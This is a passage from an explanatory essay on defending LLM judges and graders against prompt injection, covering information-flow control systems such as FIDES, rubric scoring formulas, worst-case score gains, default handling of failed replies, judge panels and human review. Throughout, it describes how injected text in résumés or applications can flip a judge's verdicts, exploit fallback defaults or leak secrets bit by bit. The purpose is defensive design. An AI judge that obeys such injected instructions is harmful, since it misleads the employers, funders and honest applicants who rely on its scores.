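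This answer is more convincing for reviews than for résumés. If a toaster has 200 reviews, changing what the model concludes from one of them moves the share that call it easy to use by half a percentage point. A candidate has only one résumé, so every answer about them comes from text they wrote, with nothing to average it against. Normally a résumé also has to make impressive claims to rank well, and an employer can check those claims. An injection might get the same rank without any false statement about the candidate's career. The map-reduce pattern therefore protects the other candidates well, but the employer can still interview the wrong person.

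### How much a yes or no can carry

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, quantifies how much influence a restricted answer allows. It presents FIDES, a system for controlling AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything an agent derives from untrusted data keeps the untrusted label. Before a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, code checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted data could have influenced the decision to act.

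Strict labels would also block useful work. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting. To do this, the agent has to learn something from emails that a stranger may have written. FIDES can hide the emails from the agent and show it only a quarantined model's answer about whether they contain a meeting request.

Costa and colleagues rank types of output by how much information each can carry. A boolean, which is either true or false, carries the least, at most 1 bit. A choice from a fixed list of *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a list of eight allows 3. Free text has no limit. If the agent receives only a boolean, the emails can influence its next step by at most one bit, which is too little to tell it to send a file to an attacker. A FIDES rule can let the agent act on this boolean but not on free text from the same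 emails.

A judge needs many such answers. A rubric with 20 yes/no questions gives the submission up to 20 bits of influence, enough to select any of about a million combinations of answers, including "true" for every question.

The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure how much the answer affects the result. "Should this application get the grant?" has a one-bit answer, and whoever controls that bit controls the whole award. The output schema limits the application's influence to determining the answer, but the funder is safer only if each answer decides a small part of the result, which depends on how the funder writes the questions and sets the weights.

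### What the FIDES tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks, which use text that the agent reads to divert it from its task. The agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent, with and without the code that checks labels before an action. The last four columns give the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack.

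| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted data was not enough, because FIDES without checks could still choose to look at the data and then follow instructions in it. With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent, averaging 50% across the four settings compared with 42%. Its lead grew to 16 percentage points with o1, a model with stronger reasoning. With checks, both agents still completed far fewer tasks than the 84% that the ordinary agent completed without them.

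These results are good evidence that code can stop a manipulated agent from taking forbidden actions, but not strong evidence about judges. The version of FIDES in the tests didn't use constrained decoding, because few AgentDojo tasks needed it, so the tests never measured the one-bit limit. Costa and colleagues also inspected the attacks that AgentDojo had recorded as successful and removed some that they didn't consider real successes, including attacks that changed a piece of text without changing the agent's actions or leaking confidential data. Such changes may be a minor problem for an agent that handles money, but an attacker who targets a judge wants to change its output.

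*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) later showed the same trade-off between safety and usefulness. In its system, the agent writes its entire plan before reading anything untrusted, and code then checks how data would flow through the plan. The checks reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53% to 29%. Most of that loss came from plans in which an important action depended on untrusted data.

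Every judge has a plan of that kind, because its score has to depend on the submission. A strict rule against untrusted influence would stop it from scoring anything, so the operator has to make an exception for the criterion verdicts. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, warn that such exceptions are hard to audit. An auditor looking at a single run of FIDES can't tell whether a boolean that passed the check used the exception legitimately or abused it. They propose a small programming language that requires every exception to be an explicit instruction, with computer-checked proofs that data can't get around the labels in any other way. An agent written in it withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In the lab-report pipeline, the exception is the line that accepts the model's verdict, so an auditor knows where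 to look, and the log records each time the program used it.

Garby and colleagues also explain why a one-bit limit has to cover repeated attempts. They describe how an attacker could get a secret out of CaMeL, another protected agent, by repeating the same trick and learning one bit each time. A judge could have a similar problem if its questions contain a confidential model answer. An author who can resubmit and see every verdict might use injections to learn that answer one piece at a time. The operator can prevent this by limiting resubmissions or keeping confidential material out of the questions.

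### What a proof can guarantee

Quarantining the model and fixing its output format can stop injected text from making the system do anything outside its plan, but injected text can still make the system give a wrong answer.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, makes this distinction precise, with proofs checked by computer. The method compares a real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in what it reads. In the dual LLM version, the quarantined model has no tools, so an injection can't add an action, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan sends out a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer to a question. The attacker can't cause an extra message but can choose which of the two is sent. The lab-report program has the same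 structure, since an injection can't add a line to the code but can change whether an existing line adds 25 marks.

A second paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), gives a test for whether an attacker has made an agent do something it shouldn't. The agent fails if it does something the reference agent could not have done. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. If text in the invoice makes the agent pay a second person as well, the agent fails, because no invoice would make the reference agent pay two people. If the text only changes the name of the person to pay, the agent passes, because an ordinary invoice could have had that name on it.

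A judge could pass this test even if every mark it gave was undeserved. If an injection gets a bad lab report 100 marks, the reference judge could have given a perfect report the same mark, so under this test the injection caused nothing new. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' point that a good résumé would also rise in the ranking has the same gap, because it also compares the attacker's result with what some honest submission could have achieved. A teacher wants to know whether this particular submission deserved its mark, and neither a proof about the plan nor a restriction on the output can establish that.

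Dongol also gives an example of a yes/no check that fails badly. A support desk releases order details to customers who give the right credential in an email. A quarantined model sees the credential and the email, and answers whether the email contains the credential. An email asserting that the check has already succeeded might persuade the model to say yes, and the same email would then work for every customer.

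Dongol found real failures of this kind in records of Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to guard an account with an access code. One 18-character input opened 43 accounts, which had 36 different codes. All 43 prompts accepted the right code and refused a wrong guess, so a simple test would have suggested that they worked. Dongol picked these accounts because they failed, so they don't show how often such checks fail.

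The fix is to give the model a smaller job. It extracts whatever credential the email contains, without seeing the correct one, and code compares the two. We can often divide a judge's work in the same way. A recruiter can have the model extract the start and end dates of each job and let code add up the years, instead of asking the model whether a candidate has five years of experience. The model then can't change the arithmetic or the threshold.

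This division protects a judge less than it protects the support desk. An attacker who doesn't know a customer's credential gains nothing by making the model extract a wrong one, but every candidate knows that an earlier start date looks better. A quotation check helps, because code can reject any date that isn't in the résumé's visible text. Candidates can still lie, but some who would have used a hidden trick will have to write the false date where an employer can see it and ask about it. This is perhaps the best argument for the whole pipeline.

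### Rubric graders already in use

AI developers already compare models using graders that split the work this way. HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, tests how well models respond in 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote the criteria and assigned each one between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or unhelpful content. A grading model judges whether a response meets each criterion. Code then adds up the points for the criteria met and divides the total by the maximum possible score. Suppose a response can earn 7 points for advising an emergency call and 5 for asking about allergies, and loses 4 for recommending an unnecessary drug. A response that advises the call and recommends the drug, but doesn't ask about allergies, gets (7 − 4) / 12, or 25%.

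PaperBench, also from OpenAI in 2025, asks AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Its rubrics are trees whose branches end in a total of 8,316 small requirements, and a model marks each requirement as met or not met. Code then works back toward the root, taking a weighted average of the branches at each fork. If one branch has twice the weight of another and the agent completes only the heavier one, that fork scores 67%.

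A newer example gives the model slightly more freedom. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, a benchmark from Meta, wrote 820 problems, of which 528 have a rubric, typically with six criteria. The grading model gives each criterion a score *s* between 0 and 1 and states its confidence *c*, also between 0 and 1. With *n* criteria, the result is

(*s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*c*ₙ) / *n*.

If a response fully meets all six criteria but the grader is 60% confident on each, the response scores 0.6. An injection could raise that to 1 by making the grader more confident, without changing any of its answers. This couldn't happen if the grader answered only yes or no.

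The developers built all three graders to measure ability. Separate criteria give partial credit and show where a model went wrong, which a single score can't do. Patel and colleagues had experts write criteria that each cover one thing and make sense without the model answer, such as "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters". They tested the rubrics with several grading models and rewrote criteria that the graders were often unsure about. That is good practice for a secure judge too, because an injection can more easily suggest a generous reading of an ambiguous question. They also call the separate checks a defense against models that exploit shortcuts, which is a different problem from a person writing text to deceive the grader.

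Penalties like those in HealthBench would make a crude attack backfire. If an injection made the grader answer "yes" to everything, the response would also lose points for every harmful thing on the list. An attacker could get around this by asking for whichever answer to each question helps the response.

GIM's correction for lenient graders shows how the two purposes differ. Patel and colleagues had five models grade the same responses and found that their average leniency differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. They corrected for this with one fixed adjustment per grader, which works well when a grader is equally lenient on every submission. But an injection makes the grader lenient on a single submission, and a fixed adjustment doesn't remove that advantage.

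## The case for leaving consequential outcomes to fixed rules and people

A computed score still depends on the model's answers, and one injection can change several of them at once, as Sahoo and colleagues' tests showed. A pass mark can magnify the effect. Suppose a city pays €2,000 to any storm-damaged shop that scores at least 60 out of 100 on four equally weighted questions. A shop that meets two of the four scores 50 and gets nothing. If an injection changes one answer to a false "true", the score rises by only 25 points, to 75, but the shop gets the full €2,000.

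The most cautious position is that no payment, hire, rejection or final grade should follow from a model's answers alone. The model can still sort applications, find evidence and raise concerns, but fixed rules and people decide the outcome. This protects applicants from the model's own mistakes as well as from manipulation, and it gives them someone to question. *AI's latest casualty peer review and how to prevent more* similarly argues that peer review breaks down once nobody can trace a judgment to an accountable person.

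### Ways to limit the model's authority

The city can start with hard gates. Before any payment, code looks up the shop in the business register, confirms that the bank account belongs to the shop and checks that the shop hasn't already received a grant. These facts come from records that the applicant doesn't control. A gate that relies on text in the application, such as an invoice number, is weaker because the applicant may have made it up. Checking the model's report that the shop is on the register isn't a hard gate, because an injection in the application can change that report.

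Code can't judge whether a repair plan is sensible, so the city may still want the model's opinion. One-way authority lets the model flag or lower a result but never approve one. The model might flag an application whose costs look too high, and staff would investigate. An application with no flags would still need their approval. An injection could at most suppress a flag, leaving the application where it would have been without the model. The drawback is that staff have to approve every grant, which takes little time when few applicants can win, as with a single job, but a lot when most of them qualify.

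Even letting the judge lower scores can be dangerous if people other than the applicant can add text to the file, such as a former employer who writes a reference. Tomazini and colleagues found that models follow hidden instructions to reject as well as to accept, so a flag that sends the file to a person is safer than an automatic deduction.

A review band sends scores near the pass mark to a person. Some grading models are more lenient than others, so without a band, the choice of model could decide many close cases. The city's scores move in steps of 25, so its band would have to include both 50 and 75. A band works well for close cases that nobody has manipulated, but poorly against strong attacks. For example, an injection that makes every answer "true" gives a score of 100, which falls outside the band and so wouldn't be sent to a person.

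Random audits can reach the scores that a band misses. Suppose code randomly picks 5% of the approved applications after scoring, and a person judges each one from scratch. If 20 shops have copied the same injection, the chance of auditing at least one of them is 64%, and staff can then search the other applications for the same wording. A shop that cheats alone has a 95% chance of escaping the audit. Taking the money back would not be enough to deter it, because cheating would be profitable on average unless the penalty exceeded 19 times the gain, or €38,000 for a €2,000 grant.

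Appeals can help a shop that loses unfairly, but they don't catch undeserved grants, because the recipient has no reason to complain. A person should hear the appeal, because the same model may repeat its mistake.

Code can also limit how many decisions take effect before a person reviews them. If the city pays at most 20 grants between reviews, even an injection that nobody foresaw and that works every time can cost it at most €40,000 before anyone has a chance to notice.

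### When the judge returns nothing usable

An applicant may also gain by preventing the model from answering. Constrained decoding rules out most malformed replies, but a model can still refuse, time out or reach a length limit halfway through. The code then needs a default outcome, and some defaults benefit the applicant who caused the failure.

The table gives the result for two shops under the city's rules. The cheating shop meets two of the four criteria and sabotages the reply about one it doesn't meet. The honest shop meets three, and an accidental fault affects the reply about one of them.

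| Default for the missing answer | Cheat (deserves 50) | Honest shop (deserves 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the question and rescale the score | 67, paid | 67, paid |
| Count the criterion as met | 75, paid | 75, paid |
| Count the criterion as not met | 50, refused | 50, refused |
| Hold the application for a person | Person decides | Person decides, after a delay |

Counting the criterion as not met removes the cheat's incentive, but it refuses an honest shop for a technical fault. It would also reward a rival who could plant text in the honest shop's file. For a criterion that deducts marks, the strict default is to count it as met. Holding the application for staff to review is the safest choice, although attackers could try to overwhelm them with broken applications. A hard limit of one application per registered shop would make that harder.

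In *AutoSec-RAN*, Mishra, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested a model that answers security questions about mobile networks. Their judge, Gemma-4-31B, gave each answer marks between 0 and 1 for avoiding unsupported claims, for correctness and for usefulness to an analyst. Code weighted the marks at 30%, 50% and 20%, and left an answer out of the average if the judge's reply was still malformed after up to three retries. The average across the test was 0.713, just above the threshold of 0.70.

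This default was reasonable for their purpose, because nobody was trying to break the judge and a malformed reply may have nothing to do with the quality of the answer. In a contest, though, it would reward anyone who could break the judge on their weakest answers. Mishra and colleagues report both an average of 0.515 on one type of question, which they had deliberately left out of the training material, and an overall average of 0.755 without those questions. The results suggest how much a contestant could gain, since making the judge fail on the same questions would automatically produce the higher figure as the overall score.

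Some tasks don't need a language model as the judge. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care and scored their answers with ordinary code. The models had to put their answers into fixed fields. The code repaired common slips, such as a misspelled field name, and compared each answer with a reference, using lists of synonyms and drug names. Two oncologists independently checked a sample of 225 results. Their agreement with the code was 0.94 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

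An order to award full marks has no effect on this scorer, because the code compares words and doesn't follow instructions. A contestant could still exploit the comparison, because on some questions a word overlap of 0.35 with the reference answer counts as a match. The right vocabulary might therefore earn credit for a poor answer, although the code also looks for contradictions. The method also needs a reference answer for every question, and original essays and research proposals don't have one.

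Zhang and colleagues also leave unusable answers out of their accuracy figures, but they count them separately. A contest organizer who kept a similar count could investigate anyone with an unusual number of unusable answers.

### What laws and conferences require

Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The effect would probably be significant enough for a rejected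 job application but not for a weekly homework mark.

Having a person sign off on the score may not be enough. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) summarizes a ruling on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. The banks decided on the loans, but the court held that a score is itself an automated decision if banks give it a determining role. By the same logic, a computed score could count as the decision if recruiters nearly always follow it. The test in the British version, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, is whether a person had "meaningful" involvement.

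Article 22 could change, because the EU is negotiating a reform of the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced the member governments' negotiating position on October 21 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed on its own position. An early Council draft appeared to drop the proposed changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group.

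The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The article doesn't require a person to approve every result. It requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even that rule has exceptions for policing and border control.

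Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets a start date of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include employment decisions and education, as the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions notes. For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterward, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company could therefore keep using an old résumé screener for years without meeting Article 14, but the GDPR would still apply to the screener's decisions.

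*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can build a clear override button, but an employer can give recruiters so little time per résumé that they never use it.

Scientific conferences have stricter rules than these laws in some respects. One aim of the *LLM Policy* of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, is to keep human assessment a crucial part of reviewing. For 2026, the conference offered two policies. One banned any use of language models in reviewing, while the other allowed some help but did not let reviewers ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses or have it write the review. Under both, reviewers remained responsible for everything in their reviews, as ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* states. ICLR also held its 2026 reviewers responsible for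 their reviews. It required them to disclose any use of a model, as well as area chairs, who write the summaries that guide final decisions.

ICML enforced its ban with prompt injection. According to the blogger leimao's *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, the conference hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, telling any language model to use certain phrases in its review. If a review contained the phrases, a person checked it before the conference took action. This is one-way authority in practice, since the automatic check could flag a review but not punish anyone. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The papers belonged to 398 authors who, as reviewers, had used language models after agreeing not to.

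### Reviewers who tire or defer to the score

The ICML case also shows the main weakness of relying on people. These reviewers had promised to judge the papers themselves but passed the work to a model. An author could have used the trick that caught them to make the model praise the paper. Heavy workloads are one likely cause. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes an extremely high load on unpaid reviewers at ICLR 2026 and suggests that some may have felt they had to use AI to finish. A rule that adds more human reviews without adding reviewers could make the problem worse.

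Even a person who does the work may defer to a score they have already seen. In the SCHUFA case, the German court that referred the dispute found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). This is a court's finding, not an experiment, and bank staff may often have had good reasons to agree with the score. But a reviewer who nearly always follows the score gives little protection against a manipulated one. If auditors who see the score first accept four out of five undeserved passes, they will catch about as many cheats in 50 applications as perfectly careful auditors would in 10.

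A simple remedy is to hide the model's score and comments until the reviewer has recorded their own verdict. An injection can distort both, as it did in Choi and colleagues' experiment. ICLR has adopted a similar rule for 2027, under which reviewers must write an initial report without AI and can be penalized if their final review differs substantially from it. The rule targets reviewers who outsource their work, but it also makes them form an opinion before a model can influence it.

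A second model can't replace a tired reviewer, because models share blind spots. For 35.7% of the questions that Zhang and colleagues took from cancer treatment guidelines, none of the nine models gave a correct answer. Nobody had manipulated the models, and adding more of the same kind would not have fixed these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a clinical system should detect when a model has reached its limits and pass the decision to a doctor. An attacker makes this detection harder, because a manipulated model may give no sign that it has reached its limits.

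Human review is also expensive. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, estimates that evaluating 1,000 outputs costs roughly $1,000 or more with people, $10 to $50 with an LLM judge, and one cent with code that checks for an exact match. At $1 per human evaluation, a funder that used a model on 1,000 applications and had people read 200 of them would spend $210 to $250, about a quarter of the cost of having people read them all. A long grant application would cost far more than a dollar to read, but the proportion would be similar.

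The savings depend on how many cases a person must handle. A city that expects to approve 600 of 1,000 applications saves little if staff must approve every grant, so it might settle for hard gates, audits and a limit on payments between reviews. An employer with one vacancy can have a person read the 30 best résumés. But the other applicants would lose their chance because of a score that nobody checked, which is the outcome this position is meant to prevent. The employer can reduce the problem by auditing some rejections and offering appeals, but can't remove it without reading every résumé.

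## How far a manipulated answer can move a computed score

When code computes the score, the operator can calculate the most that an injection could gain. Each criterion *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, and *b*ᵢ is 1 if the model answers that the submission meets the criterion and 0 if it answers that it doesn't. The computed score is

100 × Σ *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where Σ stands for a sum over all the criteria. An attacker gains by flipping a "no" to a "yes", and gains nothing from a criterion that the submission already meets. The largest possible gain is therefore

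100 × (total weight of the unmet criteria that the attacker can flip) / Σ *w*ᵢ.

*Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, applies the same scoring formula to a benchmark of 65 research questions. Each question has about 14 yes/no criteria, with weights from 1 to 3. With a typical mix of weights, one false "yes" raises a score out of 100 by about 4 points on a minor criterion and about 12 on a core one.

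### An example with ten criteria

Suppose a charity funds every community garden application that scores at least 70. An honest judge would give these answers about one application.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the land | 20 | No |
| Realistic budget | 15 | Yes |
| Named person in charge | 15 | Yes |
| Water supply | 10 | Yes |
| Support from neighbors | 10 | No |
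| Plan for upkeep after the first year | 10 | No |
| Timetable | 5 | Yes |
| Wheelchair access | 5 | Yes |
| Composting | 5 | Yes |
| Way to measure results | 5 | No |

Without manipulation, the score is 55. Flipping the answer about the land raises it to 75, which is enough to pass. Flipping the answers on all four unmet criteria raises it to 100, the same maximum an injection could get from a model that gave the whole verdict, so splitting the judgment into ten questions has not reduced the worst case. But the charity can now see which criteria the extra 45 points would come from and prevent an attacker from gaining some of them.

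Permission to use the land is a good criterion to start with, because the city keeps a record of it. If code looks up the record instead of asking the model, the attacker can flip only the other three criteria, so the highest possible score is 80. That still passes, although reaching a passing score now takes at least two flips. If the charity also caps the score at 60 for any garden without permission, no manipulation of the model can make this application pass.

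| Design | Highest score after manipulation | Can it pass at 70? |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the whole verdict | 100 | Yes |
| Model answers all ten questions | 100 | Yes |
| Code answers the land question | 80 | Yes |
| Code answers it, and a "no" caps the score at 60 | 60 | No |

If the model answered the land question instead, a single flip would add 20 points and remove the cap as well.

Without a cap, the 20-point weight does not make land permission essential. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) measures this with failure score retention, the share of the score that a response keeps after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. Here it is 80%, so a garden without land permission could pass even if nobody manipulated the judge. To prevent that with weights alone, the charity would have to raise the weight from 20 to 35 and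 leave the others as they are. Land permission would then carry 30% of the total weight, even in comparisons between gardens that all have it. The guide treats weights as a claim about what matters most, which experts can check, and a cap leaves the weights unchanged.

Another way to limit the damage is to cap the points that each group of criteria can add. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria in several categories. Fixed rules decide some criteria and a model judges the rest. A category with a weight of 7% can add at most 7 points, however many criteria it contains. The weights are meant to make each category count according to its importance, but they also limit an attacker who can manipulate only one kind of question. A charity could put all the criteria that the model judges into categories worth 40 points in total, so that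 no injection could gain more than 40 points.

Some criteria in MBABench-2.0 apply only to certain tasks, and when one doesn't apply, its weight goes to the other criteria in its category. In a contest, this rule has the same weakness as dropping an unanswered question. An injection that made the garden judge mark land permission as not applicable would raise the score from 55 to 69.

### Penalties an attacker can hide

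Some rubrics, like HealthBench's, also deduct points for faults. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle Saudi dialect and culture, sets out the formula:

100 × (Σ *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ − Σ *p*ⱼ*e*ⱼ) / Σ *w*ᵢ.

Here *p*ⱼ is the penalty for fault *j*, and *e*ⱼ is 1 if the judge finds the fault. The denominator counts only the positive criteria, so a bad enough response scores below zero. An attacker can now also gain by flipping a "yes" about a fault to a "no". The largest possible gain includes every deserved penalty that the attacker can hide.

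Suppose the charity deducts 15 points for invasive plants, and the application from the example includes some. Its honest score falls from 55 to 40. Hiding the plants restores the 15 points, and also flipping the other unfavorable answers raises the score to 100. The deduction therefore increases the possible gain from 45 points to 60.

Penalties can change a score substantially even when few criteria carry them. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) describes a set of 3,934 criteria, of which only 415 have negative weights. In its worked example, an answer scores 4 out of 4 on a criterion with weight 10, 2 out of 4 on one with weight 5, and 3 out of 4 on a fault with weight −10. The total is 50 − 30 = 20 weighted points out of a possible 60, or 33.3%. An injection that hid the fault completely would raise the score to 83.3%, even if the scores on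 the other two criteria stayed the same.

The charity could reword the penalty as a requirement, such as "uses no invasive plants", worth 15 points. The attacker would then need a false "yes" instead of a false "no". The total weight would rise from 100 to 115, so the flip would add 13 points instead of 15, but the attacker could still gain from it. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial reasoning, gets a similar effect without rewording anything. It adjusts each score by the lowest score the rubric allows, which makes the result less sensitive to how a criterion is worded. *MetaRubric* (2026), a method for rewarding models in training, converts every answer to a scale on which a higher number is always better, subtracting the judge's score from 1 for a fault. An operator who does the same can list every answer an attacker would want to raise without overlooking the penalties.

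### Flips that happen together

The largest possible gain does not show how likely that gain is. Suppose an injection has a 10% chance of flipping each of the four unmet criteria in the original example, without the penalty. The expected gain is 10% of the 45-point maximum, or 4.5 points. It is the same whether the four flips are independent or the injection always flips all of them or none.

The chance of passing, however, depends on whether the flips happen together or independently. If they happen together, the injection raises the score to 100 one time in ten, and the application then passes at any pass mark. If they are independent, the chance depends on how many points the application needs.

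| Pass mark | Points needed | Chance of passing, independent flips | Chance of passing, flips together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 34.4% | 10% |
| 70 | 15 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 80 | 25 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 90 | 35 | 0.3% | 10% |

At a threshold of 60, flipping any one answer is enough for the application to pass, and because the flips are independent, the attacker has four separate chances. At 70, flipping the land answer alone is enough. That accounts for 10 of the 12.5 percentage points, and flipping two or three of the other answers accounts for the rest. At 80, no single flip is enough. The independence of the flips can protect the charity only when the application needs more points to pass than its heaviest unmet criterion is worth.

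A long checklist of small criteria limits how many points each false answer can add, but it also gives an attacker many chances to get a few false answers. For example, an application that needs 10 more points to pass and has ten unmet criteria worth 5 points each will pass if the judge wrongly marks any two of them as met. If manipulation has an independent 10% chance of succeeding on each criterion, the chance of at least two successes is 26%.

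Real flips probably fall between the two extremes. Suppose the injection takes over all the answers 5% of the time and otherwise flips each one independently, with the overall flip rate for each answer still 10%. The chance of passing at 80 is then 5.8%, mostly from the complete takeovers. To know its risk, a charity should record which answers change together, because the average flip rate for each criterion is the same in all these cases.

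An LLM judge's mistakes tend to lean in one direction even when nobody is attacking it. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points, and the model returned usable verdicts for 180 answers. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, and its mistakes almost always favored the person being judged.

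The number of mistakes per answer had a variance of 0.72, compared with 0.47 if they had been independent, so an answer that got one undeserved point was more likely to get another. This was partly because five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes. An attacker who found such a line would have a much better chance of raising the score than the average error rate suggests, and a heavily weighted line would raise it further. The judge got 4.7% of the individual verdicts wrong, but with a pass mark of six points out of ten, it would have made the wrong pass/fail decision for 10% of the answers.

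Zhu's results come from one model, and the answers were built from standard sentences that a judge can easily recognize. Zhu expects more mistakes with a realistic rubric.

Judging each criterion in a separate call reduces one source of clustering. In a single call, a judge's general impression of an essay can spread to all of its sub-scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this on Brazilian school essays with five sub-scores each, using the correlation left between sub-scores after statistically adjusting for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. Across six cheaper models, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when each sub-score had its own call, although one of the six did not improve. Separate calls help less against an injection that addresses every question.

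### Why ten bits can be more than a score out of 100

Ten yes/no answers carry more information than a whole-number score from 0 to 100. The answers have 1,024 possible combinations, or 10 bits, while the score has 101 possible values, or about 6.7 bits. Measured in bits, the garden rubric gives an injection more influence than asking a model to write down a score does, so any limit that yes/no answers place on the score doesn't come from their carrying little information.

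Adding up the answers reduces the number of possible outcomes again. The garden rubric can produce only 21 different scores (0, 5, 10 and so on up to 100), which is about 4.4 bits. But the number of bits depends only on how many scores an attacker can choose from, so a low number doesn't prevent an attacker from choosing 100.

Yes/no answers protect the systems that read the verdicts, as in FIDES. To protect the score, the operator has to rely on isolating submissions from each other, on the weights, and on gates and caps that use facts from outside the submission.

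### Panels of judges

Asking several models each question and accepting the majority's answer can also reduce the risk. If an injection has a 10% chance of fooling each of three judges independently, it fools at least two of them 2.8% of the time. In the garden example, that would cut the chance of passing at 70 from 12.5% to 3.0%. But if the same injections fool all three judges, the chance of a flipped answer stays at 10%, and the charity pays for two extra judges without reducing its risk.

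Models make many of the same mistakes even when nobody is manipulating them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a panel of better judges may be less diverse.

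Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned this similarity into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, the panel is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

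All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. When they agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People disagree on many of the questions, which makes a "wrong" answer less clear-cut, but the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even where at least 80% of people agreed.

Newer judges show the same pattern on rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, took the most confident mistakes of two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, on criteria with several levels and checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had judged the same cases. The three models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time and the Decider's 86.5%, when independent errors would have produced about half. Combining judges into a jury never gave a statistically significant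 improvement over the best single judge.

These figures all describe errors made without an attack, and attacks could behave differently. An injection tuned to one model's quirks may fail on the others, in which case a mixed panel would help more than these figures suggest. The evidence so far is only moderately encouraging, since *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that between 50.5% and 62.6% of attacks carried over from one open model to another. If an attack fools one judge 10% of the time and, when it does, has a separate 55% chance of fooling each of the other two, it wins a majority at least about 8% of the time. That is much closer to the single judge's 10% than to the 2.8% expected if three such judges failed independently.

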